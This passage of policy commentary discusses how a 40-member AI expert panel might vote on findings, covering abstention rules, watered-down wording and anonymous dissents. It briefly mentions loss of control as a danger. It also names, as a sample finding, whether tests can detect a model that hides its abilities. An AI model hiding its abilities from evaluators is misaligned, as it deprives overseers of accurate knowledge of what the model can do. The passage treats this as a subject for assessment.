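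The outcome of a two-thirds vote would depend on how the rule treated abstentions. With 40 members, two-thirds of the full panel is 27 votes. Suppose the panel votes on whether loss of control is a realistic danger within ten years, and 22 members agree, ten disagree and eight abstain because they work on languages or education. The finding fails if the rule counts all members, but passes if it counts only those who vote, since 22 is just over two-thirds of 32. The panel would have to choose between these rules before anyone knew which side would benefit.

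A vote also gives the drafters a reason to weaken a sentence until it passes. Nearly everyone can support "could lead to loss of control", so readers would learn very little from 40 votes for it. For probabilities, a panel would do better to print the range of its members' estimates, as Socolow suggested for climate scientists. Votes would be more useful for narrower findings, such as whether current tests can reliably detect a model that hides its abilities.

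Dang recommends signed dissents, which would help readers weigh the dissenters' interests on a panel that includes company employees. But some members work for governments or state institutions, and a public vote could cause them trouble at home even though they serve in a personal capacity. The panel could publish the vote count and the dissenting reasons without names, and let members sign if they wish. Readers would then know less about the dissenters' interests, which is another reason to publish declarations of interests for all forty members.
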